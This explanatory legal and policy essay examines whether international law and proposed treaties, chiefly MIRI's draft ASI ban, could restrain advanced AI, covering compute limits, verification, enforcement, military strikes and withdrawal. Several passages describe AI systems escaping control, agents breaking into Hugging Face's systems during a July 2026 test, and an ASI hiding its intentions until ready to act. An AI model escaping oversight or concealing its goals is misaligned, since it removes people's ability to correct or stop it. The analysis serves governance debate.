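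Accidental extinction, however, would not be genocide under the Convention. If developers lost control of a system and it killed everyone, they would not have intended to destroy a protected group, and even extreme recklessness does not amount to specific intent. Attributing the intent to the AI system would not help either, since the Convention provides for punishing persons and no court has treated a machine as one.

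The Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a protected group "as such", which means targeting its members because they belong to it. An AI system that killed all humans would destroy every protected group, but it would not be selecting its victims by group membership. Even a person who set out to end all human life would be hard to convict of genocide, though they would be guilty of mass murder. A government that ignored the risk of accidental extinction might breach its duty to protect life, but it would not breach the Genocide Convention.

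### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding treaty devoted to AI is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that activities involving an AI system, from its design to its retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess and reduce risks and provide remedies for violations. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with those values, but does not require it to impose one.

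The duties are strictest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party may either apply the treaty's main obligations to them or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". In the declarations recorded under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Norway says it will apply the obligations to private companies, the EU says it will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine chooses other measures.

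The exemptions matter more for the most dangerous systems. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty could therefore cover tests like those of July 2026, in which agents acted against real systems, but not a secret military project.

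The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. By autumn 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May, and because the EU is not a member of the Council, its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

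Until then, the signatories have only the limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh describes the treaty as "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it mainly lets governments show support for regulating AI. If it enters into force, a conference of the parties would interpret it and follow how states carry it out, but would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. Druzin and colleagues add that the treaty does not specifically address extinction.

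### What states already owe

The duties with the firmest legal basis are fairly modest. Parties to the Covenant must protect people on their territory from foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. Customary law also requires every state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious physical harm elsewhere. A government would find it hard to defend its conduct under either rule if it hosted frontier developers but never assessed the danger, could not inspect their work and had no plan for a system that escaped control.

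It is much less certain that either duty covers human extinction as such, or that a state owes the duty to protect life to people abroad. The case for a duty to ban advanced AI is weaker still, because both duties let governments choose their methods. It would become strong only if the evidence showed that no lesser measure could reduce the danger enough.

No one currently enforces any of these duties against the states that matter most. Schwab and colleagues report the view of Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control over AI development as a strategic imperative. This may well be right as a prediction of American conduct, but it is wrong about the law, because the United States is a party to the Covenant and is also bound by customary law. The duties have not lapsed through disuse either, since states and courts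 regularly apply them in other fields and governments have had only a few years to apply them to advanced AI.

The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. The opinion could make it much harder for the United States or China to claim that it has no duty to restrain advanced AI, though it would not compel either state to act.

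## How would the proposed AI treaties handle breach, enforcement and exit?

The main draft AI treaties rely on their members to detect and respond to breaches, and none gives a court jurisdiction over disputes. The most detailed draft would also let a member attack a data centre in a country that never joined. Such an attack would very probably be illegal unless the UN Security Council had authorised it. Researchers and campaigners wrote all of these drafts, and no government has adopted one.

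### What the MIRI draft would ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with anything like today's methods would probably destroy humanity. In November 2025 its staff published a model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Article I bans parties from developing or deploying ASI and from letting anyone under their jurisdiction do so. Parties must also "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to stop ASI in countries outside the treaty.

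A ban on ASI alone would be hard to apply, because nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore limits the number of computing operations used to train a model, which inspectors can count. It bans training with more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build ASI, so an accuser would not have to prove intent, which has been the hardest part of most genocide cases.

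The other main limits are on hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a declared site open to inspection. Parties must also track new chips from the factory onwards, restrict research that would make training much more efficient, and punish researchers who break the rules.

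The draft's promise that each party "does not develop" ASI creates an avoidable doubt about whether it would be binding, because treaties normally use "shall not". Lawyers often take the absence of "shall" as a sign that governments intended only a political commitment, and similar doubts surround the Budapest Memorandum. The draft's withdrawal clause and its references to "obligations" are strong evidence that it is meant to bind, but the normal wording would be easy to use.

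### Who would decide that a party had cheated?

The draft sets up an Executive Council that acts by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China. A technical body does the daily monitoring, and either Council member can veto its decisions.

Under Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can go to the Council, which can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. The draft has no compromissory clause giving a court jurisdiction over disputes. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its provision encouraging parties to take suitable disputes to the ICJ.

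The Council therefore could not find the United States or China in breach without that country's consent. Either could also block a challenge inspection (a search of a suspected site at 24 hours' notice) on its own territory. The United States used its Security Council veto to similar effect in 1986, after it lost the case Nicaragua had brought against it.

A veto does less damage where the treaty requires permission for an activity. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10²² operations, so a refusal by either keeps the run from starting. The draft handles delay similarly. If the technical body cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, failure to agree meant only that the UN had no army. Here, failure to agree would cost chip owners money and give them a reason to cooperate. But a Council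 member could veto the technical body's decision to shut down that member's chips. Requiring chips to stay off until both members certify them would close this gap.

The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the two powers check on each other. Each runs its own verification programme and receives everything the technical body learns. Any party may also respond to a breach on its own evidence, even if a veto blocks an official finding. This right is more useful to China or the United States than to a small country with no satellites to gather that evidence.

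*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published online by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book by MIRI's leaders, avoids the veto. Its council has fifteen members, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for elected states, and a majority can order an inspection or find a breach. This is fairer to the other parties, but the United States and China would be much less likely to accept it.

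### What verification can and cannot detect

Inspectors and intelligence agencies could probably find the largest data centres, because the buildings are huge and use enormous amounts of power. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Small clusters are much harder to find, and governments would have to search for them using sales records, interviews and tips from whistleblowers. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them asylum.

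At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips and measure power use and network traffic. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so these measurements help show whether someone is training a new model. It is harder to tell what people are doing with a model that already exists. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered less because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up progress towards ASI. Models have improved a great deal since, so the problem is now more serious. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on running AI models, concludes that a treaty limiting capabilities would above all need a way for outsiders to confirm what a model can do.

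Secret research is probably the hardest breach to detect, since a few people with ordinary computers might do it. It could also undermine the other limits by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could stay under the ceiling and match a model that would take 27 times as much computing today.

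Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are optimistic that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But detecting a breach does not stop it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that someone still has to investigate suspected chip smuggling and act on it.

Enforcement also requires time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheat could reach the leader's frozen level. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only 5.74 months if it cheated after two years. As this catch-up time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time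 falls below 6.89 months, and the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the pause unworkable from the start.

These figures rest on illustrative assumptions, but the basic relationship is plausible. That relationship is a problem for Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a five-year pause by the United States and China. The MIRI draft partly addresses the problem by letting the Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

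### From sanctions to military strikes

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows any party to take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, is trying or about to try to develop ASI in violation of the treaty's limits. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force.

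Under the article, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must not serve as a pretext for annexation or regime change. The attacker must publish its targets and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States and China can each veto a finding against itself.

The numerical limits make this trigger more exact than the UN Charter's "threat to the peace". But the attacker still decides whether its evidence is credible. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments presented evidence of weapons that turned out not to exist.

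Scher and colleagues explicitly included the use of force because they think the treaty depends on deterrence, and that deterrence is more reliable when states know what to expect. Their argument about deterrence is reasonable, but it does not make an attack lawful.

### Could a treaty license an attack on a country outside it?

A treaty cannot give its parties a right to attack a state that has not joined. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Suppose Alba and Corvia join the MIRI treaty, and a third country, Dorland, stays out and trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. Dorland has broken no promise, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter still protects it from attack.

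Article 103 of the Charter, which puts Charter obligations above those in other treaties, confirms this. Article XII permits Alba to use force but does not require it to, so Alba can comply with both treaties by not attacking. If Alba does attack, it cannot use that permission as a defence.

Article XII could endanger the rest of the treaty. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and Article 44 does not allow the offending clause to be severed. If the ban on force is peremptory, as most scholars think, a clause authorising illegal attacks could void the training limits too. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the clause as covering only force that is already lawful. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 supports this reading by describing the treaty as acknowledging a right that states already have.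 The drafters could remove the risk by adding that any use of force must comply with the Charter.

The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51. That right requires an armed attack or, on many views, an imminent one, and a training run is neither. The best counterargument is that a state facing extinction cannot wait for the attack, because by then it could no longer respond. Some lawyers interpret "imminent" to include the last chance to prevent an attack. But Alba would still need evidence that this particular project was about to produce something deadly. Exceeding the limit would not prove that, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous. It would also be hard to classify a catastrophe that nobody intended as an armed attack.

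State practice offers little support. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Most international lawyers who wrote about the 2026 attack on Iran thought it illegal. Scher and colleagues list the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites among their precedents, but as evidence that such action is feasible, not that it is legal.

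An attack on a party has a somewhat better legal basis, because that state agreed to Article XII in advance. In the closest precedent, a 1960 treaty, Cyprus let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether it ever allowed military force. A government that objects when an attack is imminent can also argue that it has withdrawn its consent.

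The Security Council could make an attack lawful by authorising it. The MIRI draft assumes that the United States and China are working together. If they are, only Britain, France or Russia could veto a resolution, so authorisation would be easier to obtain than usual.

Measures short of force are much easier to justify. Unless a trade agreement prevents it, parties can generally refuse to sell chips to Dorland, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refuse to trade certain chemicals with outsiders. Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. If it causes damage comparable to a bomb's, most governments would treat it as force. A milder operation may still violate Dorland's sovereignty, and Alba would then need a legal excuse. It could call the operation a countermeasure if Dorland had breached some other duty, such as the duty to prevent serious harm abroad. It could also plead necessity if the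 operation were the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger.

Even when a state may lawfully use force, the laws of war allow it to strike only military objectives. A commercial data centre is normally a civilian building unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. Article XII requires parties to minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is looser than existing law.

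### The compute cap of 2023

Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, published a simpler design two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would also ban systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop, and would require governments to regulate those above 10²¹. The treaty would need only two states to ratify it, and would take effect 60 days after the second did.

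Most of the treaty's enforcement would depend on later talks. Parties promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would verify compliance, and to negotiate rules for independent inspections. Until then, they report their own hardware to "relevant international authorities", none of which exists. The ban would apply from the first day, but the parties might never create the agency, just as UN members never concluded the agreements on armed forces that Article 43 of the Charter calls for. If two parties disagree about a breach, they must negotiate or choose some other peaceful means, so an accused state could avoid any judgment by refusing every proposal.

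In September 2026, Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* called for bilateral agreements as a first step towards a worldwide ban. A bill introduced in the British Parliament that month would require the government to champion such a ban abroad.

### Punishing people, or building AI that refuses

A treaty could also make the people who build AI criminally liable. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest extending the International Criminal Court statute's definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to develop ASI at humanity's expense. The threat of prison might deter engineers more than sanctions on their country would, and arresting someone is far less dangerous than bombing a data centre.

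However, the court would struggle to try most of the people concerned. It can normally try someone only if the crime took place in a member country or the accused is a citizen of one, and neither the United States nor China is a member. Members would also have to accept a new definition of crimes against humanity, because the current one requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Domestic penalties, which the MIRI draft already requires, would work better as long as the government wants to apply them.

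*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states configure their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. If Corvia told such an agent to help plan a secret training run, the agent would refuse. Other governments could then monitor Corvia's daily conduct less intrusively, provided they could verify how it had built its agents. The paper also proposes making states legally responsible for what these agents do, and suggests special panels to settle what the treaty means.

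This could help with routine matters such as export licences, but it is a weak safeguard for a ban on ASI, because Corvia could give the work to people or to an unrestricted agent. The paper also focuses on agents that states use, while private companies do most frontier development. And governments would be banning ASI largely because nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably obedient, so it would be unwise to rely on obedient AI to uphold the ban.

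### How a state would leave

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight earlier treaty regimes end. They include the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None sets out conditions for judging that its purpose has been achieved and ending it entirely. They deal mainly with early withdrawal by individual states, and several allow a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

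Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training. These conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave sooner with four months' notice.

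Finke keeps the notice period short in case a country outside the treaty catches up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that had to wait longer than that to withdraw might fall behind. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke also suggests that an outsider catching up could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That would be difficult to argue, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and the literature already discusses this one.

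Finke assumes that the members could not switch off one another's chips and would face only minor material penalties for cheating, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation is a weak restraint if cheating could bring a decisive lead over every rival, and Finke admits that the value of a good reputation partly depends on continued trade between countries with and without advanced AI. A fixed term creates another problem, because companies that expect the limits to expire can spend the last year preparing to race.

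The MIRI draft has no end date and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the earlier withdrawal clauses they found. A state that wanted to leave to build ASI would probably not comply, but it would then be in breach while still a party, and the other parties would have months of warning.

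Article XV adds that a former party can still face Protective Actions. But after withdrawal it is an outside state, like Dorland, and the treaty gives no one a right to attack it. The commentary cites the sanctions imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council imposed those sanctions, and they bound North Korea because it was a UN member.

Technical locks might be a better safeguard than threats. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's computing clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. A state could then leave the treaty but could not keep a working AI industry. Engineers have not yet shown that such locks would resist a determined government.

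### The drafts against the old failures

Earlier treaty duties went unenforced because their institutions never formed, an accused state could veto action, no court had jurisdiction, the duty was vague, or states could easily leave the treaty. The proposed AI treaties avoid some of these faults.

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Created by the treaty, with technical annexes still to write | Agency left to later negotiation | Organisation set up during the first five years |
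| Who can block a finding of breach | The United States or China | No body exists to make one | Not specified |
| Court with jurisdiction | None | None | Not specified |
| Main limit | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | A cap on computing, with no figure |
| Notice to leave | 12 months, with chips surrendered or disabled | 6 months | 4 months |

The MIRI draft also lacks an article on how it enters into force. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every state that negotiated it would have to consent first, so one reluctant government could delay the treaty for all the others.

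A compromissory clause would be easy to add. The ICJ usually takes years to reach a judgment, but it can issue emergency orders quickly. In 2022 it issued one against Russia within three weeks of Ukraine's application. Russia ignored that order, and a great power might also ignore one about AI. The clause would be most useful to smaller parties, which have no veto in the Council and might otherwise have nowhere to contest an accusation before another state acted on it.

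## Is an AI treaty worth having if it may go unenforced?

An AI treaty could be worth having even if nobody punished breaches, provided that inspectors worked from the start and the leading countries slowed down together. A treaty that contained only promises would be of little use against artificial superintelligence (ASI), because after a disaster there might be nobody left to hear a state's complaint. Writers who take the danger seriously disagree about whether a treaty is the right goal, and they argued about it publicly in April 2026.

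### The dispute of April 2026

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues that an AI ban has to work everywhere, because an ASI built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built in California. He wrote partly to oppose violence by individuals, after someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. He says that stopping one company or researcher would achieve almost nothing, because others would buy the same chips and carry on. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research, in his view, would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity.

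Yudkowsky wants governments to gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He acknowledges that this relies on force, but wants the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the penalty for not paying tax. He grants that some treaties are not really enforced but insists that this one must be. If North Korea built a secret data centre, he would want other states to warn the country and then destroy the site with conventional weapons, even though he believes North Korea has about 50 nuclear bombs. Such a strike would very probably be illegal without authorisation from the UN Security Council.

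A writer replying on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, also rejected the violence but thought international law would not work. The writer called it mostly fictional wherever states' interests diverge sharply, citing North Korea's bomb and Russia's breach of the Budapest Memorandum. The writer also doubted the proposed enforcers, saying that the United States and other powers tend to make large threats and then retreat while declaring success.

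Commenters had a good answer to the charge that international law is a fiction. Police leave many domestic laws unenforced, which does real damage, but nobody concludes that a country's whole legal system is imaginary. They also pointed out that North Korea's first nuclear test came 21 years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that sanctions on Iran lasted for decades. These examples do not show how much the law contributed, but they do show that the reply's generalisation is too sweeping.

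The doubt about the enforcers is harder to answer, because a threat deters only governments that believe it. Yudkowsky proposes stating the threat very plainly. He mentions a theory that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took Britain's polite warnings for weakness. A commenter disputed this, saying that Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had persuaded him that Britain was bluffing and had supplied translations from British newspapers that favoured appeasement. If that is right, plainer wording might not have helped, since a government that wants to go ahead can usually find an adviser who thinks the other side will back down.

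### Can anyone win the race?

During the Cold War, each superpower expected devastating retaliation if it struck first, so neither could hope to win a nuclear war. According to the reply, AI looks different to governments because the first to build ASI might be able to prevent retaliation altogether. Although the reply describes this advantage as probably an illusion, since an uncontrolled system would destroy its builder too, governments act on the payoffs they expect.

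A simple calculation shows why their expectations matter so much. Let V be what a government thinks it would gain by winning, L what it would lose in a catastrophe, both compared with a world in which everyone holds back, and p the chance that the winner loses control. Racing looks worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × V is greater than p × L, which is the same as

p < V / (V + L)

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, a government races whenever it puts p below 10 per cent. Two governments with the same goals can therefore disagree about a treaty simply because they estimate p differently. The formula leaves out the fear that a rival will win, which makes racing more tempting.

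According to the reply, leaders probably won't raise their estimates in time. Scientists eventually agreed about climate change, but most countries still did little. With AI, the decisive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Commenters were more hopeful, because most officials still think of AI as a source of better weapons and surveillance. According to one, people outside Silicon Valley readily accept that machines far smarter than humans would be dangerous, but don't believe anyone will build them. Mass unemployment could quickly change their minds.

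Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay listed what preceded earlier agreements on dangerous technology: a clear demonstration of the danger, a near-disaster, public horror, and the loss of any hope of winning. In April, the commenter found almost none of these for AI. During a test in July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This demonstrated the danger to some degree, but it has not removed the hope of winning.

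In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should be able to agree on a ban. This is sound if governments accept that nobody could control it, but the American government evidently doesn't. In November 2026 its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One commenter had already concluded that the main obstacle to a treaty was the small group of Americans who are ahead and want to stay there.

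### Could anyone catch a cheat in time?

Enriching uranium takes specialised plants that give off heat, vibration and traces of radiation. The reply argues that computing is much easier to hide, because a country such as Russia could spread a training run across tens of thousands of ordinary servers, which satellites would not detect. It adds that a ban on the best chips would encourage researchers to find methods that don't need them. A commenter objected that training needs fast connections between machines, and that a project using even 1 per cent of the world's processors would be hard to hide.

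Rough arithmetic partly supports each of them. Suppose an ordinary server can sustain 2 × 10¹² operations a second, and Corvia secretly uses 20,000 of them. Ignoring delays between machines, the servers would reach the 10²⁴ operations at which the MIRI draft bans training in about nine and a half months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 79 years. At present, then, a hidden network of ordinary servers could break the draft's limit but could not match a frontier developer. But if the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then in four years the same servers could reach the ability of the 79-year run in about one year.

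A treaty based on counting chips would therefore work best early on and become less effective over time, unless it also slowed research into more efficient methods. It would be a way to gain time, and its value would depend partly on how people used that time. The reply proposes a much wider search for other solutions. One commenter took this to mean mainly more technical safety research, and warned that such research can also speed up AI. The training method behind ChatGPT, for example, began as safety work.

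### When only one side complies

The reply's most serious argument is that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because the most cautious developers would stop while secretive governments carried on, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons. Another of its claims is that some outcomes are worse than extinction, such as an authoritarian government with an ASI that obeys it.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it seems. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, and American anthrax bombs would not have made the Soviet ones any less dangerous, so it lost little by complying alone. A state that complied alone with an ASI treaty could lose much more, because a lead of a few months might determine who holds power. The worry is therefore more reasonable than the Soviet case suggests.

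Commenters questioned how large the harm would be. One imagined a treaty that raised the chance of vast suffering under a dictatorship by 1 per cent but lowered the chance of equally vast suffering from an uncontrolled ASI by 5 per cent. Such a treaty would be worth having even though it helped the dictator. The figures are invented, but the two sides do need to compare these risks. The more likely someone thinks it is that ASI can be controlled, the more reason they have to fear that a cheat will build it first.

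The same commenter thought an American halt would hold everyone back for at least a decade because China would need that long to catch up. That seems far too long, since Chinese developers already train strong models on the chips they have, even though Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are many years behind.

Treaty law would also let Alba suspend its own performance if it discovered that Corvia had materially breached a ban like this, though suspension would restart the race. Alba would still lose the time before the discovery and the time it took to start again. Good inspection would shorten the first period. The second would depend on what the treaty required Alba to give up, and a treaty that made it destroy its chips would leave it much more exposed than one that made it switch them off.

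### What an unenforced duty is still good for

Suppose Alba and Corvia join an AI treaty, Corvia breaks it, and no one acts for some years. Alba is still in a better position than it would be with no treaty.

A treaty lets Alba demand that Corvia stop training runs that Corvia could otherwise say were its own business. If the duty is *erga omnes partes* (owed to all the parties), even distant parties can make that demand at any meeting of the parties, whether or not a court can hear the case.

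The breach can also make some of Alba's responses lawful. An unlawful training run by Corvia could justify Alba, as a countermeasure, in no longer performing a duty it owes Corvia, for example under an air services agreement. Alba needs no such justification to refuse Corvia a favour, such as an invitation to a research project.

Domestic law may matter more, since private companies build most frontier AI. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, but it required each party to prohibit the weapons at home. In 1974 Britain made developing them a crime punishable by life imprisonment. Neither the treaty nor Britain's law restrained the Soviet government. But prosecutors, company lawyers and employees can use a national law even when other governments ignore the treaty behind it, and they have much easier access to a laboratory than any foreign inspector.

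If a duty is still in force, a state can also invoke it without new negotiations after years of disuse, as Bosnia did when it sued under the Genocide Convention in 1993. Negotiating a new agreement can take years. Members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate one on pandemics but did not adopt it until May 2025, and it left national health policy to each government. If states had already agreed on an AI treaty before the incidents of July 2026, a party could have invoked it the same week, unless all the parties had abandoned the duty by then.

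### Why revival may come too late

The Genocide Convention also shows how long revival can take. The ICJ's judgment against Myanmar came nine years after the army's operations began. It can still help the Rohingya who survived, because they can return home or receive compensation. The law of state responsibility is largely built on the assumption that after a breach there is someone to compensate and a situation to restore, which would not hold if ASI killed everyone.

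Faster procedures would not solve the problem, since a state can ignore an emergency order, as Russia did in 2022. Yudkowsky adds that a system far more capable than humans might hide its intentions until it was ready to act, so there might be no visible breach to complain about before then. An order to stop also cannot retrieve copies of a dangerous model that a developer has already published.

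Reviving an unenforced AI treaty could still help if the first serious accident were frightening but survivable, provided states could get the treaty working before the next one. The legal duty can return at once, but states would need time to assemble inspectors, chip records and tested methods for examining a data centre. UN members never supplied the troops envisaged in Article 43 of the Charter, even when the Security Council badly needed them. Governments can agree on sanctions quickly, as they did against Russia in 2022, but they cannot reconstruct ten years of missing chip sales records. It therefore makes sense for negotiators to insist on monitoring from the first day and, if necessary, give way on penalties.

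### Where governments stand

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement on AI (the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Finland and Norway led the effort, joined by countries including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders say that AI must remain under human control and ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of ability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

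The statement is not binding and does not propose a ban on ASI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. Britain has since moved a little closer to the statement. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, the two governments promised to work together on AI security and international governance.

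On 23 September Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he told each country to regulate for its own people. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean advanced AI in general, so he was rejecting far more than a ban on artificial superintelligence. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had urged international cooperation at the same meeting.

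China took nearly the opposite position on institutions and was guarded about limits. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for an early global framework with broad support, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China has helped set up in Shanghai. In a July position paper, summarised in Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), China proposed a global system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large models. But the paper also says that every country may choose its own path in developing AI. China can support all of this without accepting any limit on its own training runs.

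The United States and China have found it easier to deal with each other than with the UN. They agreed on an AI hotline in September and also planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. On 19 November Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement covers the military use of AI but not its development. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips. The agreement is at least a sign that both governments will accept some shared restraint, though it may require little change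 from them, since generals have their own reasons for keeping humans in control.

Other countries can act without waiting for a treaty. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, while the EU and the United States could already punish reckless companies under existing law. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), issued for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says every country should bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. A post on a forum for effective altruists, *defeatism on ai regulation is counter productive*, adds that the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed laws on AI in the past three years. It blames much of the pessimism about treaties on people who think only the United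 States can shape international law. Exclusion from the European market could influence an American company that wants customers there, but it would do much less to stop a government, or a company with enough customers at home, from building ASI for its own use.
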